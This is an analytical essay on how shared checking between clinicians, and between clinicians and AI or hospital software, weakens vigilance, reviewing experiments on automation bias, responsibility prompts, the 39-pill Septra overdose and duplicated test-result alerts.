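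The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared but that a pilot would have expected to see. Similarly, after an error, a clinician might sincerely describe a check that could not have happened as she remembers it, so an investigator who wants to know who missed the error needs more than the staff's recollections.

### How many checkers are too many

A 25% loss in each person's performance can remove most of the benefit of adding a second person. Suppose one person working alone finds 80% of a machine's errors. Two such people working independently would together find 96%. If sharing the job cuts each person's detection rate by a quarter, to 60%, the pair finds 84%, so the second person adds 4 percentage points instead of 16.

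Adding a second checker helps less when one person working alone already finds most of the errors. If one person finds 40% of the errors, two people who each find a quarter fewer because they share the task still find 51% between them. If one person finds 90%, two people with the same loss find only 89%. In hospitals, a second checker would therefore be least useful on tasks that one careful person already does almost perfectly.

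After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. One of his reasons was what he called social shirking. Guards, unlike backup parts in an engineered system, are aware of one another, so each may do less.

In a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) sets out the numbers behind Sagan's illustration. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and every extra guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with milder assumptions, in which every extra guard multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the combined effectiveness under each assumption.

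| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a second guard is useful, a third is useless and a sixth is disastrous. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards keep helping a little. Bunn finds the multiplying versions more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think that guards become useless in groups of six. That is weak evidence, since the managers could be wrong. His main and stronger objection is that nobody had public data on how much guards shirk, so Sagan had shown only that more guards *could* reduce security.

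The Berlin experiments provide a little of the missing data, at least for students. Sagan's first step, from 75% to 60%, is a loss of one fifth, slightly smaller than the loss in Berlin. But the Berlin teams had only two members, and the assumptions differ most for larger groups, so the experiments don't show what happens in a hospital when a doctor, a pharmacist and two nurses all see the same alert.

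Bunn also points out that people can be more effective in a larger group. A guard who might otherwise run away, expecting to lose, may stand and fight as part of a larger force. On a ward, a junior nurse who doubts the software's dose might be more willing to stop the infusion with a colleague beside her.

Sagan had two other reasons for his warning, and both have parallels in hospitals. The first is that one fault can disable every safeguard at once. His example, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*, is an extra aircraft engine, which can keep the plane flying if the others fail but could also catch fire and destroy them. A wrong body weight in the electronic record may be the medical equivalent, like the confusing label that misleads both nurses. The software, the pharmacist and the nurse all rely on that weight, so a wrong dose will pass all three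 checks unless somebody weighs the patient.

The other is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan cites research that found safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents began leaving the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it installed screening software and then gave pharmacists less time for each order.

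In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan put Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation of a guard force. The site became less secure as the force grew because of a shared fault, a guard who secretly worked for the attackers. The chance of recruiting such a guard rose with the size of the force. Shirking did not cause the decline in security, but it made the decline worse and wasted much of the extra guards' effort. An extra nurse brings no comparable danger, so the result gives hospitals more reason to worry about wasted effort than about a ward becoming less safe as it adds checkers.

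### Following a partner who has already checked

In the control room, both partners looked at the same chamber at the same time, but clinical checks more often happen in sequence, as with the heparin order.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2022), Cymek and Manzey studied pairs who inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second inspector could see how well the first had done. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole inspection alone.

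The second inspector's behaviour makes some sense, because if the first inspector catches nearly everything, further searching seldom finds anything. The same would apply if the first inspector were a machine. The 2023 experiment tested this with an industrial robot arm called Panda.

The analysis covered 42 students, who inspected 320 images of circuit boards for cracked components, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they uncovered and for how long. Some students worked alone while the robot supposedly inspected a different set of boards. The others received boards that the robot had apparently already inspected, with defects marked in red. In fact, the robot inspected nothing, and the researchers had chosen in advance which defects to mark.

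The marks were perfect for the first 240 images. The last 80 images contained 24 defects, five of them unmarked. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, and students working alone found 4.2. The reported p-value, 0.029, fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study needs repeating with more people.

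The researchers had expected students with a robot partner to search less, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they uncovered or how long they spent. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The most likely explanation is that the students with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. *Lean back or lean in?* cites similar findings, including a study in which most pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

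This is a problem for anyone who uses computer logs to prove that a check took place. A log could show that a radiologist opened every image and spent the usual time on it, even if she paid less attention because the software had gone first. The Berlin control-room figures may also understate the problem, because they include as complete any check in which someone opened both readings.

### Loafing or reasonable trust?

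The researchers present the robot experiment as a study of loafing, but it can't separate loafing from trust. Students who followed the robot had just seen 240 images with no unmarked defects. Students working alone had been finding defects themselves, so by the last block they had much more reason to expect further ones. The red marks might also have drawn the eye away from the rest of the board. Both effects could occur with a simple marking tool that nobody would think of as a partner. A third group, with the same marks but no talk of teamwork, would have helped settle the question.

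The students also had good reason to trust the robot at first, because it missed none of the first 72 defects. It then missed five of the next 24, and a student could discover that its accuracy had dropped only by continuing to search. Hospital software that staff were right to trust could similarly become less accurate when the supplier updates it or when the ward starts to admit a different kind of patient.

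Even with a less attentive student, the combination worked well overall. The robot marked 19 of the last 24 defects. If the student left those marks in place and found another 3.3, together they caught about 22. Students working alone found about 80% of the defects across the experiment, which would be about 19 out of 24. A hospital that looked only at the total would rightly conclude that the machine had helped. But when the robot missed a defect, the student was more likely to miss it too than a student working alone. If that defect were a tumour, the patient would have been better off with a reader who had no machine.

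Skitka found the same pattern in another experiment with the flight simulator. Students with the automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, and students without it to about 84. But when the aid failed to announce six events, students with it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed an average of 0.18.

Skitka also asked students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". Those who agreed more strongly made more errors. This is the most direct evidence here that people can treat a machine as another responsible party, which would be close to diffusion of responsibility. But the students answered after the flights, so we can't tell from their answers whether handing over responsibility caused the errors.

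Other experiments with machine partners have had mixed results. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a study by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. They worked about as fast and as accurately in every condition. People with the robot tended to report making the least effort, but their output didn't confirm this. In a series of experiments on AI team members, Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues (2025), in *Idle Minds*, found that the effect on loafing depended on whether people perceived an AI as present and how confident they were in their own knowledge. If this holds for clinicians, the same software could affect a new doctor and an experienced one differently.

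Some of the disagreement is about terminology. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think them through. This overlaps heavily with automation bias, and individual feedback may not fix it. Feedback worked in Berlin when the problem came from sharing a job with another person, but none of these experiments showed that it works for someone who trusts the machine too much.

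### From students to wards

The participants in Berlin were mostly students in their twenties working on a task they had just learned, and nobody got hurt if they missed a fault in the imaginary reactor. A nurse has years of training, a professional licence and a patient in front of her, which should make her less willing to leave a check to someone else. The nurse trial does suggest a smaller loss in professionals, about 10% against 25% in Berlin, but the nurses were checking medicines rather than a machine, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

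The short sessions could bias the results in the opposite direction. The control-room task lasted 48 minutes and the robot task about 90, while a pharmacist may use the same screening program for years. People with partners were still reducing their checks when the control-room experiment ended, and nobody knows whether they would have continued. *Lean back or lean in?* also suggests that loafing may be more common in real workplaces, because students in a laboratory assume that someone is studying their behaviour.

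The partners in Berlin were also strangers who weren't allowed to speak. Nurses can ask each other "Have you checked the pump?", and a team that has worked together for years may have settled who looks at what without writing it down. That should prevent some of the duplicated and missed checks seen in the control room. But an unwritten arrangement could fail when an agency nurse who doesn't know it joins the shift.

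The system's answers were easier to verify in the Berlin task than in most clinical checks, because anyone who doubted them could find the right answer with two clicks. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan has to interpret the scan herself, and she may be less sure of her own reading than of the machine's.

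## How clinicians check AI advice, and whether naming the responsible person helps

A doctor who consults an AI system alone can't leave the checking to a colleague. If she accepts a wrong answer, the reason must be her knowledge, her attention or her trust in the system. Researchers have studied this by recording what doctors do when the advice is wrong. A few experiments also test whether people catch more of the system's errors when they work in a group or are told who is responsible.

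### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors increasingly use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to think through a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the cases. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

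Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning at 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time. The flawed set also included three cases with sound advice. If doctors did as well on those three as the other group did, they got only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice right, even though some of them never looked at the advice.

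The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none. It also had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course reduced the harm, only that it didn't remove it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw AI advice. The 46 participants, dermatology doctors from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so CORA generated all of its wrong answers itself.

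Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also allow a split by whether CORA was right:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing it | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Wrong advice did damage, but CORA was right seven times out of eight, so the gains were much larger than the losses. A doctor who copied CORA every time would have scored 87.5%, more than the doctors scored by using their judgement. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they were right and CORA was wrong, but rejected CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 where it was right and they were wrong, so their checking added more errors than it removed.

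This doesn't mean that hospitals should let the software decide. The doctor and the software have the same information when they answer a question from an examination bank, but a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient and notice something that nobody typed in.

When CORA was wrong, doctors who had the right answer were much more likely to give it up if they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's answer. They kept their own answer in 8 of 23 decisions when they saw support, and in 23 of 25 when they saw none. These judgements were not randomised, and a doctor whom the answer had already persuaded may have been readier to see support for it. Relying on the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But the doctors were checking CORA against evidence that CORA had selected,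 which is much like a primed double-check.

### Whether the machine's reasoning helps

An explanation might give the doctor something better to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, each with a scan. One group had no AI. The other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4, an older model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

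Radiologists with the step-by-step version did 12.2 percentage points better than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats brought gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors.

Their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4 had both the diagnosis and the explanation wrong, radiologists given the list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. The reasoning therefore did no better than the diagnosis alone at exposing errors. The list seems to have done harm, perhaps because, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest, five named options look like a complete set.

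The formats also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the bare diagnosis, while its first choice on the list was right on 65%. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step version no longer had a significant advantage, so some of its benefit may have come from better answers.

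The timing of AI advice may matter as much as the format. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which doctors deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but were more easily misled when the AI's output came early. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite work on older diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones barely helped. These findings are compatible because doctors who haven't made up their minds are easier to influence, whether the advice is good or bad.

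### Images and experience

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

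Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, since correct suggestions presumably raised the accuracy rates used for comparison.

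In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each read every scan with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart, and the software raised a false alarm on half the scans. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely flagged spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software and 7 of 30 with it, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly normal both times.

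But the least experienced readers also gained the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. A department that took the software away from its trainees to protect them from false alarms would miss more aneurysms.

All the groups read faster with the software, by about a quarter on average. Many of the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had tuned it to miss as little as possible, and worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. The experiment didn't test that assumption, because the researchers had chosen scans on which the software raised false alarms.

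Experience seems to protect doctors more in some tasks than in others. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar effects at all levels of experience. Kim's groups had only three radiologists each, so the immunity of the most experienced could also be due to those particular individuals.

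Experiments with many wrong AI answers measure how doctors react to errors, not how often errors would harm patients. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%). Twelve observations (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, equal to a tenth of the number of AI errors. Pathologists who used such a system every day would see few errors and get little practice at catching them.

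### When a group consults the machine

A second person might notice what the first one missed, or might make everyone more willing to accept the machine's answer. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this outside medicine. They asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw each defendant's record and the prediction from COMPAS, an algorithm that several American states have used. Some workers decided alone, and others had to agree on an answer in a group chat.

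Groups followed the algorithm more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and were no more accurate. In the chat logs, some people used the algorithm's prediction as the starting point for their own, and groups that disagreed sometimes used it to break the tie, which may explain these results. If two doctors used software instead of arbitration, they could settle a disagreement without anyone looking at the case again.

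Groups whose members differed more in how they think relied less on the algorithm, but they were no more accurate. Relying less on an algorithm helps only if the answers people reject are the wrong ones.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that teams relied on AI less than individuals did. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 students, some working alone and the rest in six teams of four. A simulated chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly and 6 incorrectly. They based their conclusion on the students' errors and comments, which also suggested that discussion with other people improved performance more than the AI did.

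Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but two differences between the experiments might explain their conflicting results. Natali's students all wrote down their own answer before they saw the chatbot's, while Chiang's participants saw the prediction from the start. The tasks also differed, because a team member can prove the answer to a logic puzzle to the others but cannot prove that a defendant will reoffend. Clinical work includes both kinds of problem. A nurse who thinks the software has miscalculated a dose can show her colleague the calculation, but a radiologist who disagrees with the software about a faint shadow can offer only her opinion.

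Evidence from real clinical teams is thin. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses who worked with an AI system in a simulated unit. Consulting the AI went together with proposing new explanations and speaking up in the better-performing teams, but not in the weaker ones. The researchers did not assign teams to consult the AI more or less, so good teams may have made better use of it. The result also concerns how people talked and does not show how many of the AI's errors they caught.

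Doctors don't always defer more to a machine than to a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from AI rather than a colleague. This may be because overruling software is less awkward than overruling a colleague.

### Four statements about responsibility

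If doctors check less because they feel they share the job with the AI, telling them that they alone are responsible should make them check more. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 105 licensed doctors on a Chinese online platform to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group.

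Each doctor read their group's statement about responsibility, then diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the doctor recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses agreed, the doctor moved on to the next case. If they differed, the doctor could revise their answer, with a reminder suited to their group.

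| Group | Message to the doctor | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None about responsibility | 59.2% | | |
| Full responsibility | You alone are responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | .93 |
| Equal sharing | You and the AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | .07 |
| Prompt at disagreement | Where you and the AI differ, verify the information and take responsibility for the decision | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | .004 |

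Out of ten cases each, doctors in the prompt group got about one more right than those in the control group, and doctors in the equal-sharing group got about one fewer. Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no visible difference, perhaps because most doctors already assume they are. The interval includes both a useful benefit and a similar amount of harm.

The comparison between full responsibility and equal sharing is the most relevant to diffusion of responsibility, because both groups received a statement and a reminder and only the message differed. Doctors in the equal-sharing group were 10 points less accurate than those in the full-responsibility group (P=.047), as diffusion predicts. This evidence is weak, because Liu and Wu compared all six pairs of groups and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The prompt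 group's advantage over the control group would remain significant.

### What the prompts may have changed

Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the doctors felt, and they describe diffusion as only a plausible explanation. An equally plausible one is that "equal" sharing sounded like a recommendation of the AI. A doctor who is told that the AI carries half the responsibility may infer that its opinion deserves half the weight. She could then follow more bad advice while taking her duty just as seriously. It is also unclear whom the doctors thought they were sharing responsibility with. The article describes the statement as dividing accountability between doctors and the AI's developers, but the study protocol, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, refers to the AI system itself, which can't answer for an error as a company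 can.

The successful group differed from the control group in more than responsibility. Its prompt included an instruction to verify the information, which could improve accuracy on its own. According to the protocol, these doctors also saw how confident the AI was in its answer. If that rating was accurate, it helped them judge when to defer to the AI. The experiment can't separate the effects of responsibility, the instruction and the confidence rating, although the article says that the responsibility structure was the only difference between the groups.

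Doctors in the equal-sharing and prompt groups agreed with the AI more and changed their diagnoses more than doctors in the other two groups, but the equal-sharing group had the lowest final accuracy and the prompt group had the highest. Explaining this difference would require knowing how often ChatGPT was right and whether each change made the diagnosis more or less accurate, but the accuracy tables don't separate ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. The prompts may have helped doctors reject bad advice or accept good advice, but only rejecting more bad advice would be a better check on the AI.

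The second main outcome, calibration, is harder to interpret. Liu and Wu rescaled each doctor's confidence to between 0 and 1, scored a right diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and defined calibration as the absolute difference between confidence and score, so lower is better. They reported averages of 0.150 for the control group, 0.193 for the full-responsibility group, 0.383 for the equal-sharing group and 0.040 for the prompt group.

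By that definition, 0.040 is barely possible. The prompt group got 28% of its diagnoses wrong, so a doctor of average accuracy who was equally confident about every case could score no better than about 0.28. A score of 0.040 would require near certainty about every right diagnosis and almost no confidence in any wrong one. The figures make more sense as a measure of overconfidence, calculated as average confidence minus the share of right answers. On that reading, doctors in the equal-sharing group were about 88% confident and 50% right, which would be worrying. But the paper defines the measure differently, so the figures are weak evidence until Liu and Wu explain them.

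It is also odd that every group had exactly 24 doctors. The paper describes simple randomisation, which would produce that result only about once in a thousand trials. The platform may have recruited until each group was full, which would probably do no harm, but then the paper describes its method incorrectly.

### Accountability can work in both directions

Earlier experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people expect to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the Berlin results on individual feedback, but not the results of the attempt to make professional pilots accountable. Telling a doctor "You are responsible" is vaguer than either of these measures because it doesn't specify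 who will ask for an explanation, or about what.

In a small pilot study, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists reading chest X-rays for lung cancer were misled more by wrong AI results when they believed the results would stay in the patient's file than when they believed the results would be deleted. A permanent record should make it easier to tell afterwards who missed an error. But it also makes disagreeing with the AI riskier for a radiologist, because if she overrules it and is wrong, the file will show that she rejected its warning.

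Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up a finding flagged by the AI even if they doubted that the aneurysm existed. Another said that the doctors who request scans are unsettled by such findings and expect a radiologist who disagrees with the AI to justify it. These radiologists know who is responsible, and knowing this puts pressure on them to go along with the AI. The patient may then have another scan, or an invasive test with risks of its own.

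### Warnings about a particular case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings that didn't mention responsibility would help doctors judge AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light based on the average of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning (1.4 to 13.9).

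This makes it more likely that information explains part of Liu and Wu's result. In both experiments, the successful group learned something about the specific case, while the general statement of full responsibility gave doctors no information about where to look.

However, the traffic light is also a machine check, and the doctor may come to rely on it. It should work well on errors that researchers have planted in one model's advice, because the other models are unlikely to repeat them. But if all the models make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light could be green, which would give the doctor more reason to accept the wrong answer.

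A prompt that appears when the doctor and the software disagree has a similar weakness, because it never appears when both make the same mistake. In the dermatology experiment, doctors had already answered wrongly in 44 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, and a prompt would not have helped where both had picked the same wrong answer. Liu and Wu add that doctors might start to ignore the prompts over time.

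The prompts also depend on the doctor recording her own diagnosis first, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but hard in a clinic. If she opens the software's answer before reaching her own, there is no disagreement to detect. Hospitals that want this protection would have to give doctors time to reach their own view, although they often bought the software to save that time.

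## Orders, alerts and test results passed between people and software

A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis knows she is getting advice, but an order on a hospital computer looks settled to the nurse who opens it, because a doctor has signed it, a pharmacist has approved it and the software has not blocked it. Yet the doctor may have relied on the pharmacist to catch any mistake, the pharmacist may have assumed the doctor meant what she ordered, and both may have expected the software to block anything dangerous.

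### The 39-pill dose

In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 times his usual dose of Septra, an antibiotic. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine there, interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* and retold the case in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). The ordering system, dispensing robot and barcode scanner did not use AI.

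At home, the boy took one pill twice a day. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) explains how one pill became 39. A pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams. She typed 160, but the system kept the unit from her earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. One pill contains 160 milligrams (*Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015), so the new order came to one pill for every kilogram the boy weighed. The computer calculated 38.5 pills, which Wachter rounds up to 39.

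He counts five or six chances to catch the error after that. The table follows the order from the doctor's screen to the bedside.

| Step | What the person saw | What they took the system to have verified | What it had really verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order screen | The doctor saw the 160 she had typed | That the dose was 160 milligrams | Nothing about the unit, which it had carried over from her earlier entry |
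| Warning to the doctor | An alert, like many others | Nothing worth stopping for | It had flagged this order |
| Pharmacist's approval | The new order and another alert | That a good doctor had ordered this dose on purpose | Only that the doctor had entered the order, which it had flagged again |
| Dispensing robot | Nobody looked at the dose | Nobody made a judgement | Nothing about the dose; it supplied what the order listed |
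| Barcode scan | The nurse saw 39 pills and a scan that matched the order | That 39 pills was the right dose for this boy | That the pill matched the order, and that 38 more were due |

What each person believed comes mostly from interviews after they knew the outcome, so it may be tidier than their thinking at the time.

The ordering software warned of a problem, but the doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed the warnings. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert fatigue*, a page on AHRQ PSNet, the American government's patient-safety service. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, Wachter says doctors got 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, and the monitors in his hospital's intensive care units produced another 2.5 million. The pharmacist shared a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues, and alerts came up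 on every other medication, so investigating each one would have left little time for other work.

The doctor and the pharmacist trusted the software too little and dismissed its warning, while the nurse, at the end of the chain, trusted it too much. Wachter uses the case to warn about automation complacency, which describes only the nurse's error. Telling all staff to be more sceptical of computers might have helped the nurse but given the other two another reason to dismiss the warning.

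### What the nurse thought the scan would tell her

The nurse had been at the hospital for 10 months and was working on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The boy didn't object either. According to Salber, his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

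She reasoned that a doctor and a pharmacist must already have checked the order, and that the barcode would show for certain whether it was right. This part of the story is the closest to diffusion of responsibility, because she had a doubt and could have acted on it, but others before her had also had the chance. A similar belief about the software may be one reason nurses at the Sydney hospital double-checked slightly less often with electronic charts.

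Unlike the silent students in the seizure experiment, the nurse acted on her doubt, but she used a scan that could not resolve it. In Pfeiffer and colleagues' terms, the scan is a check, not a plausibility review. It compares a pill with an order, so it would catch a nurse who had picked up the wrong drug, but it cannot catch a wrong order, however many times someone repeats the scan. The earlier approvals were not two medical opinions in favour of 39 pills either, because the doctor whose approval reassured the nurse had meant to order one pill.

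Wachter thinks a pharmacy technician, before the robot, would have started pouring the pills from a jar and stopped halfway to ask what was going on. This is plausible but not certain, because the nurse also had all 39 pills in front of her and went ahead. If he is right, replacing the technician with a robot removed a check that depended on the technician being surprised. A hospital is unlikely to list being surprised by an odd order as a job duty, so nobody comparing the old job descriptions with the new machine would have noticed the loss.

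The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered after about an extra week in intensive care. In Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), Wachter said the case fitted his argument so well that he "couldn't have made it up", which is a good reason not to treat it as typical. He also believes computers have made care safer overall. An AI system might recognise an absurd dose better than fixed rules do, but that alone wouldn't have protected this patient, because the existing software raised a warning and two people dismissed it.

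### When two clinicians get the same alert

Hospitals sometimes send an alert to a second person in case the first one misses it. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) examined this practice by tracking 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans and X-rays at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics between November 2007 and June 2008. The alerts didn't involve AI. A radiologist marked an image as abnormal, and the records system posted an alert on the screen of the clinician who had ordered it.

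If that clinician was a trainee, a specialist or someone covering for a colleague, the system also alerted the patient's regular primary care clinician. The researchers treated both recipients as responsible and gave credit if either acted. They checked the patients' records for a response and telephoned the clinicians if they found none.

After four weeks, nobody had acted on 92 of the alerts (7.7%). The odds of this were about twice as high when two people had received the alert (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). If the cases were otherwise alike, that ratio would mean about 5% of alerts were missed with one recipient and 10% with two. The interval starts just above 1, so the real difference could be very small.

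Within nine months, 26 of the 92 missed results had led to a new diagnosis, and 11 of those were cancer. Someone had opened the alert in 71 of the 92 cases, so an audit that counted opened alerts would not have caught most of these failures. Clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of the alerts they opened and 9.7% of those they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with the result. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned said that somebody else was responsible, and more may have thought so, since the researchers hadn't asked about this. But a clinician who has just learned that she missed a possible cancer has an obvious motive to say this, and she may not have thought about her colleague at all when the alert arrived.

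### Other reasons for the missed results

The hospital sent a second alert only when someone other than the patient's regular clinician had ordered the test, so these patients' care was already split between people. A covering doctor might never see the patient again, so follow-up could have failed just as often, or more often, if the system had alerted only that doctor.

Whether anyone opens an alert could depend a lot on who receives it. Nobody opened 24% of the alerts sent to two people, compared with 12% of those sent to one. But for tests ordered by trainees, the figure was 49% (94 of 192). Trainees spent only a half-day or a day in clinic every two weeks, and unopened alerts disappeared after two weeks. If all 192 went to two people, as the hospital's rule implies, nobody opened 52 of the other 415 alerts sent to two people, or 12.5%, which is almost the same as with one recipient.

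This rough calculation conflicts with Singh and colleagues' model, which adjusted for trainees and still found about twice the odds of an unopened alert when there were two recipients. The results may differ because some trainees' alerts went to only one person. Even if the rough calculation is right, the second recipient helped very little. If two people each independently left 12% of their alerts unopened, both would leave the same alert unopened only about 1.5% of the time.

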